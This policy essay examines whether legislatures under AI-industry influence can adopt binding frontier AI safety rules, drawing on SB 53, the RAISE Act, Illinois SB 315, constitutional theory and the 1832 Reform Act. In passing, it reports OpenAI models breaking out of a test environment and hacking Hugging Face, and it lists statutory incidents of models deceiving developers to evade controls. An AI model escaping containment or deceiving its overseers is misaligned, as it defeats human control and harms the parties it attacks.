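# Whether legislatures under industry influence can adopt binding AI safety rules, and what the alternatives are

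## The question and the legal terms it needs

Binding AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on the companies training the most capable AI models. They aim to prevent disasters such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack that no human directed, or escaping its developer's control. They cover only a handful of firms. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is typical. Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it takes on heavier duties once its yearly revenue passes $500 million. New York uses the same two thresholds, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies above them.

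A binding AI safety rule normally needs a vote in a legislature. But legislators rely on the AI industry for campaign money and technical advice, and the places they represent rely on it for jobs and tax revenue. One could pessimistically conclude that legislatures cannot adopt such rules.

1. Legislators' votes follow the interests of the AI industry.
2. Binding safety rules for frontier developers cut against those interests.
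3. Binding safety rules need legislators' votes.
4. So legislators will not pass binding safety rules.

If the three premises hold without exception, the conclusion follows. The argument depends mostly on premise 1, where "follow" has to mean that the industry wins even when its interest points one way and everything else points the other. The conclusion could still be true if premise 1 were false of most legislators, because a bill in an American state usually needs approval from committees, two chambers and the governor, and an industry with enough sway at any one of those stages can stop it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, before he signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

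Premise 2 is not obvious, because whether a rule hurts "the industry" depends on the rule and on the company. The California legislature noted in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already been writing and publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that makes every developer do what the largest ones already do costs the largest ones little, and might cost their rivals more. Companies also have reasons to want some kinds of law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on a panel in December 2026 for one consistent national standard in place of differing state ones (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

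Premise 3 is mostly right. The exceptions are courts that apply old general laws to new conduct, agencies that already have the necessary powers, and voters in states that let them make law directly. Even the courts and agencies usually rely on a statute that a legislature passed earlier, perhaps before the AI industry existed.

### Cannot pass, or pass weak

A pessimist might be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that a legislature under industry influence cannot pass binding safety rules. The weak claim is that it can, but the rules come late, demand little or go unenforced. A pessimist can easily switch to the weak claim when someone cites a statute, then return to the strong one afterwards.

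A single statute is enough to refute the strong claim, provided that it is binding and imposes a burden developers would rather avoid. Without the second condition, a defender of the claim could dismiss every new law by saying the industry must not have minded it, and no evidence could count against the claim. It therefore helps to decide in advance what counts as a burden. Two reasonable signs are that the regulated companies fought the rule, or that it makes them do something they were not doing before. The Illinois statute of July 2026, SB 315, is a candidate on the second sign. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no analog in California or New York. The audit requirement starts only in 2028, so no company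 has yet had to comply with it.

Refuting the weak claim takes more: a law in force before the harm it addresses, with demands that someone other than the developer sets, a penalty large enough to notice, and a record of enforcement. On present evidence the weak claim is doing rather well. SB 53 had been in force for six months when, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho reported that the law did not cover the attack. The statute's definitions suggest why. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

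- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them or theft of them, where death or injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

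A break-in that hurts nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage can qualify only under the last of these, and even then a company could argue that the exception for tests applies.

SB 53's penalties are also small, capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for companies above it. An earlier draft set the cap at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

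None of this settles the cause, because an honest legislature that was unsure what to require might have written something equally thin. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": making rules too early may entrench policies that don't work, while making them too late leaves people exposed. The report treats SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. Separating that explanation from industry pressure requires going through the drafts and finding out which provisions were removed, when, and at whose request.

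### Whom the rules bind

The duties and fines in SB 53 fall on developers. Legislators lose nothing directly by passing it, whereas they would lose by cutting their own pay or limiting their own campaign funds. A safety rule affects them indirectly, because the industry might respond by giving them less of whatever it supplies.

Campaign money is the most familiar of these supplies. Expertise is another. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 relies on the companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical knowledge. A third is economic growth. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. Even legislators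 who have never taken money from an AI company need that surplus to fund schools. (The article puts California's share at about 90% of all US venture capital and also at three times that of the other states combined. These figures are inconsistent, but either would be a lot for a state budget to depend on.)

Governments also use AI, and their statutes make allowances for that use. The amended New York State Senate text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

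Second-hand interests can also push legislators in the other direction, because legislators need votes. In one exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Premise 1 has to hold despite this pressure from voters.

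### Four tests of a binding rule

Companies, governments and journalists use "commitment", "standard" and "rule" loosely, so a fixed test is useful. A rule binds a developer if it passes all four of these:

- **Duty.** The developer must do something, or refrain from something.
- **Penalty.** The developer loses something if it fails.
- **Enforcer.** Somebody outside the company has the power to impose that loss.
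- **No waiver.** The developer cannot excuse itself from the duty or rewrite it.

A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks are a good case to study because they have existed both as voluntary promises and as legal duties.

Before 2026, developers in California published safety commitments voluntarily and had only a moral duty to keep them. No statute penalized breaking them, and no official was responsible for checking compliance. A company could also edit or withdraw its commitments at any time. Consumer-protection law does punish misleading claims, and the National Law Review noted in 2026 that enforcers already apply it to companies' statements about AI safety, but a company can avoid that liability by promising less.

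SB 53 changes most of this by creating a duty, a penalty and an enforcer. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including its danger thresholds and the security of its model weights. It faces the $1 million penalty if it fails to publish the framework or breaks it. Only the state Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

SB 53 passes the fourth test only in part. A developer cannot opt out of having a framework or of reporting critical incidents within 15 days. It must follow its current framework, but it chooses which safeguards the framework contains. If a safeguard proves expensive, the developer may remove it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The individual safeguards therefore fail the fourth test. The reporting duty passes all four tests, and so does the ban on materially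 misleading statements about catastrophic risk (which excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith).

Small differences in wording move a rule along this scale. California and New York both require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer in California can set that other schedule itself and inform the state, while one in New York needs the state office's agreement.

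### Statutes, agency rules, judgments and preemption

A **statute** is a law that a legislature passes, usually with the signature of a governor or president. It can create new duties for everyone who fits its definitions, and it lasts until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

An **agency rule** is a rule that a public body writes under a power granted by statute. It is legally binding, but only within the limits of that power. The RAISE Act lets an office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules to carry out the Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The Act does not expressly allow the office to block a model for being dangerous.

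A **court judgment** settles a dispute and binds the parties to it. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, the order will bind only OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both general laws, and does not include SB 53 among them.

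**Preemption** occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can displace state rules altogether, or it can set a "floor" that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place. Whether the executive can preempt state law without Congress is disputed. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order is not a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a privacy group's case against preemption by the executive alone. States can similarly override local law. California's SB 53, for example, overrides local rules adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

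### Where binding rules exist in December 2026

An enacted law may not yet be in force. Of the three American state statutes, only California's is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) notes that the act's penalty clause takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Illinois governor signed it on 6 July, while Latham & Watkins says 7 July.

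Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. At the US federal level, there are bills and voluntary arrangements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements that developers can decline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the sponsors of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, had not yet agreed on a rewrite.

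| Place | Binding frontier rule? | Dates | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 on the Act's original timetable | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Yes, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
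| New York | Enacted, not yet in force: RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Enacted, not yet in force: SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal law | No; bills pending | As of 1 December 2026 | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier safety statute | As of September 2026 | None |

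## Why a body may fail to write rules against its own interest

The pessimist's first premise is that legislators' votes follow the interests of the AI industry. It draws on a much older distrust of people who decide questions in which they have a stake. The legal maxim is *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "nobody should be the judge in their own case", and a version appears in the sixth-century legal code of the emperor Justinian. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, about a college of physicians that could punish people for practising medicine without a licence. The court held that the college could not be both judge and party.

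Taken strictly, the maxim would condemn a good deal of ordinary government. The legal scholar Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, collects American examples:

- In many states, legislators draw the districts that elect them and set their own salaries.
- Federal judges rule on whether laws about judges' pay are constitutional.
- Each Supreme Court justice decides whether he or she is too biased to hear a case, and nobody can review the decision.
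- Government agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and judge the prosecutions.

Vermeule thinks many arrangements that let a body decide a matter in which it has a stake are defensible. Sometimes no impartial body exists. If judges could not decide how far the courts' powers extend, Congress or the president would have to, and both might prefer weaker courts. In other cases an impartial body exists, but the drawbacks of using it are too great. It may know less about the subject, give outsiders a hold over an institution that ought to be independent, or leave officials with less reason to act. Vermeule therefore expects a critic to show not only that a body has a stake in its own decision, but also that somebody else could make the decision and that the result would be better overall.

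### Elster's case against legislatures as constitution-writers

The suspicion that a body may fail to write rules against its own interest is most natural for constitutions, because a constitution sets the legislature's powers, and a legislature that writes one could give itself more. The political theorist Jon Elster concluded in 1995 that specially convened assemblies should write constitutions. He argued that bodies that also pass ordinary laws should neither write constitutions nor have a central place in ratifying them, in a passage quoted in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009).

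Elster distinguishes three motives that can guide the people who write rules. *Reason* is an impartial concern for the long-term common good. *Passion* covers emotions such as fear, resentment, or religious and ethnic hatred. *Interest* is whatever benefits the writers themselves, or the groups and institutions they belong to. Elster's early view was that a good process lets reason guide the writers and keeps out passion and interest as far as possible.

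Elster later found this too simple. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he says that reason requires accurate beliefs about what works as well as good intentions. Passion sometimes helps, because people may need strong feelings to overcome their interests. An appeal to self-interest may be acceptable if everyone else can make one too.

Elster also separates personal interest from group interest. At the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, Oliver Ellsworth, who held federal debt but no state debt, argued that the new government should take over only federal debts. Elster thinks the influence of personal interest is always bad but has become minor, because party interests dominate modern assemblies. A large party can impose an electoral system that favours large parties, as happened in Spain in 1931. It is harder to condemn all group interests. When farmers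 and manufacturers want different things, there may be a public interest, but no procedure reliably finds it.

He also argues for a separate assembly because writing a constitution takes sustained attention, which a body that also governs lacks even if its members aren't selfish. Legislative business constantly interrupted the French assembly of 1789 as it wrote its constitution, whereas the American convention had no other work.

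Elster thinks impartiality matters more for constitutions than for ordinary laws. A simple majority can usually adopt a constitution, but amending one usually takes a larger majority, so a narrow, self-serving majority can impose its preferences on later generations. In an ordinary legislature, the next majority can reverse the present majority's decisions, and the present majority may restrain itself because it expects to lose power one day. AI safety statutes are ordinary laws, so a legislature can later strengthen a weak one or just as easily repeal a strong one.

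That ease of repeal also limits how far a legislature can tie its own hands. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2006) doubts his earlier description of constitutions as acts of self-binding. A constitution constrains its writers much less than a savings scheme that pays out only at Christmas constrains a saver. It is also hard to identify the "self" being bound, since a legislature that writes ground rules for future legislatures binds itself only loosely, and a convention that disbands afterwards no longer exists to be bound. The people who vote for a limit are therefore often not the people who will live under it, which ought to make the vote easier.

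### A test on 460 constitutions

Ginsburg and colleagues looked for self-dealing in constitutions. They gathered information on who wrote and approved 460 of the 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005, then checked each text for 21 provisions that give power to the legislature. A constitution's score is the share of those provisions it contains. If writers favour their own institutions, constitutions written by legislatures should score highest, those written by executives lowest, and those written by special assemblies in between.

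| Who mainly wrote the constitution | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Special assembly | 103 | 0.38 |
| Special assembly that became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive (a president, monarch or junta) | 84 | 0.30 |
| Other | 20 | 0.20 |

(The rows add up to 411. The article's text instead gives 411 as the total for the four named categories, with 49 others, and does not explain the mismatch.)

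Legislatures that wrote constitutions gave themselves no more power than special assemblies gave them. Their constitutions scored 0.37, compared with 0.38 for those from special assemblies. This difference is about a fifth of one provision, is not statistically significant, and is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Constitutions from executives contain about one and a half fewer provisions than the others, a difference that is significant at the 1% level. Both findings hold after adjusting for the year of the constitution.

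Constitutions written by legislatures do not score higher on legislative power, which Ginsburg and colleagues call "rather strong exculpatory evidence" for legislatures. They reason that a country that already favours strong legislatures will tend both to let its legislature write the constitution and to want a text that gives the legislature a lot of power. This alone should raise the scores of legislature-written texts, even if no legislator acted out of self-interest. Since the scores are not higher, there seems to be little room for self-dealing.

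The argument holds only if nothing offsets the effect, and a few things might. Members of a special assembly may expect to sit in the future legislature, as the paper acknowledges. Both groups would then have the same interest, and comparing them would not reveal it. The assemblies that turned themselves into legislatures have the highest score, which fits this explanation, although there are only 26 of them.

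Executives also helped produce many of the constitutions. The paper counts a constitution as executive-centred only if an executive adopted it alone or with a referendum. The 78 that a legislature and an executive produced together therefore presumably count as the legislature's work, even if a president struck out half of what the legislators wanted. Another 42 came from a special assembly and an executive together, so it isn't clear whether this distorts the average for legislatures or the average for special assemblies more.

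The score also covers only the legislature's formal powers. Self-interested legislators might have preferred an electoral system that protected their seats.

The result for executives has a different weakness. Of the 57 constitutions that an executive wrote and then put to a referendum, 36 seem to have come from military regimes. A junta would probably want a weak legislature whatever the drafting procedure, so the low scores may reflect the kind of regime more than who wrote the constitution. The paper presents all of these figures as a baseline for further work.

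Even so, the study suggests that a body with a stake in a rule will not necessarily write it in its own favour. Legislatures had about as direct a stake in these constitutions as a body can have, yet on this measure the study found no sign that they favoured themselves.

### The determinacy paradox

If pessimists are right that self-interest explains what legislators do, there seems to be little point in telling them to do better.

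Economists ran into this problem first. *Inside or Outside the System?*, a 2013 law article by Posner and Vermeule, gives a simplified history. Welfare economists used to advise governments on the assumption that officials would follow good advice. Public choice economists then tried to explain how officials behave, usually by assuming that they are rational and selfish. If that explanation is correct, the advice is useless, because officials will do whatever benefits them regardless of what an economist recommends. This is called the determinacy paradox, because the theory treats what officials will do as already determined. *Getting Substantive*, Barzun's reply to the article, quotes two economists who compared advising a government to lower tariffs with "telling the dinosaurs to wear overcoats".

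Posner and Vermeule find the same mistake throughout legal scholarship, where they call it the "inside/outside fallacy". A typical argument goes like this.

1. Officials act to increase their own power, or to help their party or their backers.
2. This causes a problem for the public.
3. So officials of some kind (usually judges) should solve the problem by acting for the public good.

Judges are officials too, so step 1 applies to them unless the author gives a reason why it doesn't. In step 1 the author explains behaviour from outside the system, as a political scientist, but in step 3 the author appeals to conscience from inside it, as an adviser. One proposal that Posner and Vermeule criticise is based on the premise that Congress is hopelessly divided by party, and it recommends a non-partisan body of experts to score proposals for scientific validity. They ask why such a Congress would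 create a neutral body and keep respecting its neutrality.

They object only to inconsistency. They don't claim that officials are selfish, and an author who assumed public spirit throughout would commit no fallacy. The paradox shows only that one can't consistently believe both that self-interest fully explains what a body does and that the same body will respond to an appeal to the public good. It doesn't show that legislatures will fail to pass AI safety rules.

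### Four ways out

Posner and Vermeule suggest four ways to escape, none of which they think is free.

An author can claim that the officials who receive the advice do care about the public good. Judges, for example, may have absorbed a norm of neutrality or may fear for their reputations. But studies find that judges vote ideologically at least some of the time, and most often in high-stakes cases, where an outsider would most want neutrality. A weaker claim is that officials are selfish 95% of the time and public-spirited the other 5%, so advice occasionally works. Posner and Vermeule answer that a little public spirit can be unhelpful in a system designed around self-interest. In Madison's theory of checks and balances, for example, each branch is supposed to fight for its own power, so a judge who declines to do so out of public spirit upsets the balance.

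That answer is weaker for AI rules, since nobody thinks safe AI depends on selfish legislators. Timing is a bigger problem. If two chambers and a governor were each public-spirited 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be public-spirited together about one time in 8,000. A scandal or disaster would presumably move them at the same time, which suggests the next way out of the problem.

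The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman's theory of "constitutional moments", when an aroused public changes the constitution outside the formal channels, seems to suggest that people who are selfish in normal times might set their selfishness aside in extraordinary ones. Posner and Vermeule object that this relies on a miracle unless somebody explains how people set their usual motives aside. For example, judges whose life tenure lets them indulge their ideology would have no obvious reason to support a reform that stopped them. Support for AI safety rules could grow without any change in motives. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, voters may pay more attention, which would give a legislator who cares only about re-election a selfish reason to support a safety rule.

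A third escape is for an official to declare a decision a one-off. When the Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, it said its reasoning was limited to the present circumstances. But if the justices feared that later judges would misuse the precedent, they had no reason to expect those judges to obey an instruction not to use it. A few appeals courts did apply the reasoning in other cases, though Barzun points out that more might have done so without the instruction. Similarly, a legislature could promise AI companies that it would pass only one safety rule, but the promise would not bind its successors.

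Posner and Vermeule's preferred escape is to give officials only advice that serves the officials' own interests. Senators rarely give up the filibuster, which lets a minority block bills, because each party expects to need it one day. A reformer could argue that both parties misjudge their interests and would gain over time from being able to legislate more. Such advice is consistent, but it depends on a coincidence, because the public good has to benefit the official and the official has to have overlooked this. Someone could tell legislators that AI safety wins votes, and cite the exit poll from the November 2026 elections. But legislators employ pollsters, so many will already know. The poll also doesn't show that voters wanted safety rules for frontier developers, only that they cared about AI.

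Posner and Vermeule add that an analyst who attributes the problem to self-interest should propose different rules instead of asking people to behave differently under the present ones. The analyst then has to find somebody with both the power and the motive to change the rules.

### Barzun's objection

Barzun thinks much of the supposed fallacy disappears when we notice that officials have different jobs. His analogy is a proposal to punish diving in football more severely. The proposal assumes that players will cheat and that referees will apply the penalty honestly, and nobody calls this a contradiction. Federal judges, unlike legislators, have life tenure and protected salaries.

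Posner and Vermeule had anticipated this. Life tenure protects judges from political pressure, but it also frees them to follow their own preferences, and when judges disagree, the party of the president who appointed them is generally the best single predictor of their votes. Barzun replies that this may be true, but it is an empirical claim about judges, and Posner and Vermeule had promised that their argument rested on no such claims.

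He then accuses Posner and Vermeule of committing the fallacy themselves. They criticise officials who give the public a false but useful justification for a decision, partly because democracy calls for honest reasons, which looks like an appeal to public spirit. They also urge other scholars to be consistent, but scholars want influence, higher salaries and the esteem of their colleagues. By their own standard, Posner and Vermeule should either show scholars that consistency is in their interest or explain why scholars have better motives than judges.

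This second objection seems only partly right. The fallacy is to call a group selfish and then appeal to that same group's public spirit, and Posner and Vermeule never call scholars selfish. Barzun can fairly ask why scholars are different, but they could give the answer he gives for judges, that they have a different job. The objection does show that the selfish explanation can be taken only so far, because someone who believed that self-interest determined everyone's behaviour would have no reason to offer public-spirited advice to anyone. A theory of industry influence can therefore support recommendations only if it leaves some behaviour outside the industry's control.

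### Calling Congress captured and asking for help

Companies capture a legislature when they pull its policy away from the public interest and towards their own. Arguing that AI companies have captured Congress, and that Congress should therefore pass a strict safety law, is a clear example of the inside/outside fallacy. Someone making this argument can repair it by explaining what would make Congress act differently next time, such as an angrier electorate or a split between the companies.

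Many people would turn to a court or an agency instead, but they also need to explain how industry influence would affect that body. Posner and Vermeule describe a dispute between two legal scholars, Einer Elhauge and Thomas Merrill, over whether courts can correct the influence of interest groups. Elhauge argued that well-organised groups have the advantage in court too, because they can choose which cases to bring and pay for better advocacy. Merrill answered that going to court costs less than lobbying a legislature, and that extra spending stops making a difference sooner in a court case. Posner and Vermeule don't settle the dispute, and either scholar could be right. But both explain how influence works in court, which people who call for "the courts" to step in usually don't do.

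Whether another part of government would be freer of industry influence than a legislature depends on what "captured" means. If it means that legislators need campaign money, federal judges with life tenure are in a different position, though many state judges face elections. If it means that legislators rely on AI companies to explain the technology, judges probably rely on experts even more, and an agency avoids the problem only if it can hire its own. If it means that a state's budget depends on AI investment, the budgets of its agencies do too. Saying only that the industry "controls the government" rules out every part of government as an alternative.

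Congress grants an agency its powers and budget, so someone who thinks Congress would never pass a strict AI rule has to explain why it would create a strict AI regulator. Legislators might want somebody else to take the blame for an unpopular decision, or the agency might have received its powers before the AI industry had any reason to object.

### Legislators are not the developers

An important flaw in the constitutional comparison is that a legislature that writes a constitution will exercise the powers it grants, whereas an AI safety rule binds developers rather than the legislators who pass it.

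Vermeule describes the maxim that no one should judge their own case as having a core and a series of extensions. The core is a judge who is a named party to the case. Further out are judges who have money at stake, judges whose friends or relatives do, and judges whose ruling would expand the power of the courts as a whole. James Madison extended the idea to legislators in *Federalist* No. 10, calling them parties to the causes they decide, and Vermeule regards this usage as at least doubly metaphorical. A legislator with an AI company among their donors belongs well away from the core, somewhere near the judge whose friend has money at stake.

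The AI industry's influence on legislators is better described as interest-group influence, which Posner and Vermeule distinguish from self-dealing by incumbents. It affects legislators less uniformly than self-dealing does. Every legislator gains from a rise in legislators' pay, but only some depend on AI companies for money or local jobs. A legislator can also replace one donor with another, whereas it is hard to see who could compensate a legislature for a permanent loss of power. A legislature should therefore find it easier to regulate AI developers than to limit itself.

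Two other differences cut the other way. Legislators understand legislatures, so they can write rules about them without much help, while they need developers to tell them what frontier models can do. And Elster's remedy does less for AI. Handing the drafting to a special assembly removes the legislature's interest in its own power, but AI companies could lobby the new assembly as well. (An assembly whose members never stand for election would at least have no use for campaign donations.)

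Parts of the AI statutes come close to the core of the maxim. When New York's legislature exempted the state's own research computing consortium from the RAISE Act, it was deciding whether a rule should apply to one of the state's own projects. The maxim fits developers most closely. California's SB 53 lets each large developer choose the safeguards in its own safety framework, which puts it in roughly the position of the physicians in Bonham's Case, an expert body with a stake in what it decides. Vermeule's reply to the maxim applies here too. Leaving the choice to developers may be sensible if nobody else knows enough to make it, but becomes harder to defend as outsiders gain the expertise. Illinois's yearly audits will bring in an outsider, although each developer will hire its own auditor.

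## How bodies have adopted rules that cost them power

Bodies have sometimes adopted rules that hurt their own members' interests. Britain's Parliament abolished seats that its members' patrons controlled, and the US Congress let a commission close military bases in members' districts. These cases suggest why people who stood to lose would agree, without relying on an appeal to public spirit, which runs into the determinacy paradox. The mechanisms were a threat of something worse, agreement on principles before details, uncertainty about who would lose, and delay. Each depended on a condition that may or may not hold for AI.

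### A threat of something worse

By 1831 most of the port of Dunwich had fallen into the sea, but its roughly 33 eligible voters still elected two members of Parliament, while Manchester elected none. In the Reform Act of 1832, Parliament took seats from places like Dunwich, gave them to the counties and the growing industrial cities, and let more of the middle class vote. The reform was still modest, since it raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote.

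Riots had been breaking out for two decades when MPs who owed their seats to the old rules changed them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite feared a revolution. Fear alone doesn't explain the reform, because the elite could have kept power and bought off the poor with higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed this offer, since the elite would have had no reason to keep paying once the riots died down. Giving the poor the vote made the promise credible because they could then set the taxes themselves.

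Their model has two groups, a rich elite and a poor majority. Each year there is a probability *q* that the poor are able to revolt. If they do, they always win, but the revolution destroys part of the economy. In a year with no threat, the elite pays nothing. In a year with a threat, it can extend the vote permanently, or keep power and pay the poor for as long as the threat lasts. Payments cannot hold off a revolution when

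V̂ᵖ(μʰ, E | q) < Vᵖ(R)

The left side is the most that the poor (p) can expect over their lifetimes if the elite (E) stays in power and pays as much as it can in every threatening year. The right side is what they expect from a revolution (R). The symbol μʰ is the share of the economy that survives one. Written out per year, the condition is

B·hᵖ + (A − B)·H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − hᵖ) < μʰ·A·H / λ

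Here A is what a unit of capital earns in the market, and B is the smaller amount it earns at home, where nobody can tax it. A poor person has capital hᵖ, and the average person has H. λ is the share of people who are poor, and β is how much people value next year relative to this one. The first two terms on the left are a poor person's yearly income under democracy. The third subtracts the payments that the elite would stop making in quiet years.

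Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people are poor, each earns 50 a year, and average income is 100. The highest workable tax is 50%, and β is 0.9. Under democracy, a poor person keeps 25 and receives 50, for a total of 75. If 51% of the economy survived a revolution, the poor would share it and get about 64 each. If threats come in one year out of five (q = 0.2), the elite's payments are worth 57 a year on average, so the poor would rather revolt. If threats come in four years out of five, the payments are worth 70.5, and the elite can keep power by paying. The outcome changes at q = 0.5, the paper's q*.

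A poor majority that can often threaten the elite is less likely to get the vote, because the recurring threat forces the elite to keep redistributing money. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without democratising. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's economics prize, makes the same argument with a simpler one-period model, in which the elite would never extend the vote if the two sides could sign an enforceable deal.

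Acemoglu and Robinson originally concluded that the elite extends the vote at the first threat whenever q is below q*. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected this proposition. The example above shows one problem with the original version. Suppose q is 0.2 and the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat. Payments now, followed by the vote later, are worth about 69 a year to them, which is more than they would get from a revolution. The elite would then prefer to pay now and wait. The inequality shows when the elite can't withhold the vote forever, but not that it extends the vote at the first threat.

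#### How well the threat explains 1832

The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as evidence, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey and made errors in presenting the evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson date the line to the bill's introduction in 1831, while Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, trace it to a speech of November 1830, before the bill existed. Also, a politician trying to win over frightened landowners would have talked about revolution whether or not he expected one.

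MPs' votes are better evidence than their speeches. The Reform Bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck compared how English MPs voted with what had been happening in their areas. After allowing for party, they found that MPs were more likely to support reform if local people had petitioned or held meetings for it, or if their county was due to gain seats. Violence in towns had less effect than petitions and meetings, and violence in the countryside had none. Because the bill passed by one vote, any of the factors that had an effect could have decided the result.

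Because this method compares MPs with each other, it can miss fear that they all shared, and MPs in quiet areas read the same newspapers as everyone else. The rural riots may also have mattered in the election Grey called after the narrow vote. Aidt and Franck found in an earlier study that places near the riots were more likely to elect pro-reform candidates.

The House of Lords is a clearer case of yielding to a threat. It rejected the reform bill in the autumn of 1831, then gave a revised version a majority of only nine in April 1832. Grey offered to resign unless the King promised to create enough new lords to pass it. The King eventually promised, and the Tory lords gave way. They would have lost the vote on reform either way, but giving in kept the new lords out and preserved their majority.

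Evidence from other countries is mixed. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats led to pre-emptive reform in Europe and Africa. But Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, reviewed every democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and found that most looked messier than a deliberate choice by those in power.

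#### The elite might gain from reform

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain the reform without appealing to revolution. In their account, most of the elite got little under the old system because politicians spent public money on favours for the few voters who might switch sides.

Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters, 20 of whom might switch sides. A politician can give each of those 20 voters £50, or build a sewer worth £2 to everyone in town. The favours win more votes. If the town has 10,000 voters and 2,000 of them might switch, the same money gives each of them only 50p, so the sewer wins more votes. The 80 original voters who used to get nothing are now £2 better off, so they have a selfish reason to let more people vote, and they outnumber the 20 who lose.

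British spending fits this account quite well. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Cholera, which killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32, gave richer townspeople a reason to want these improvements. Spending on poor relief fell over the same period, which counts against the idea that the elite was buying off the poor. Lizzeri and Persico call their account complementary to the explanation based on the threat of revolution. They also acknowledge that the poor may have gained in ways the spending figures don't show, such as through legal trade unions.

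#### Whether AI policy has a comparable threat

Voluntary safety commitments have the same weakness as the elite's promises. A developer has a reason to promise more after an incident, but less reason to keep the promise once attention moves on. This part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model fits AI well, but it also implies that if incidents kept happening often enough, voluntary concessions might become credible and reduce the pressure for a statute.

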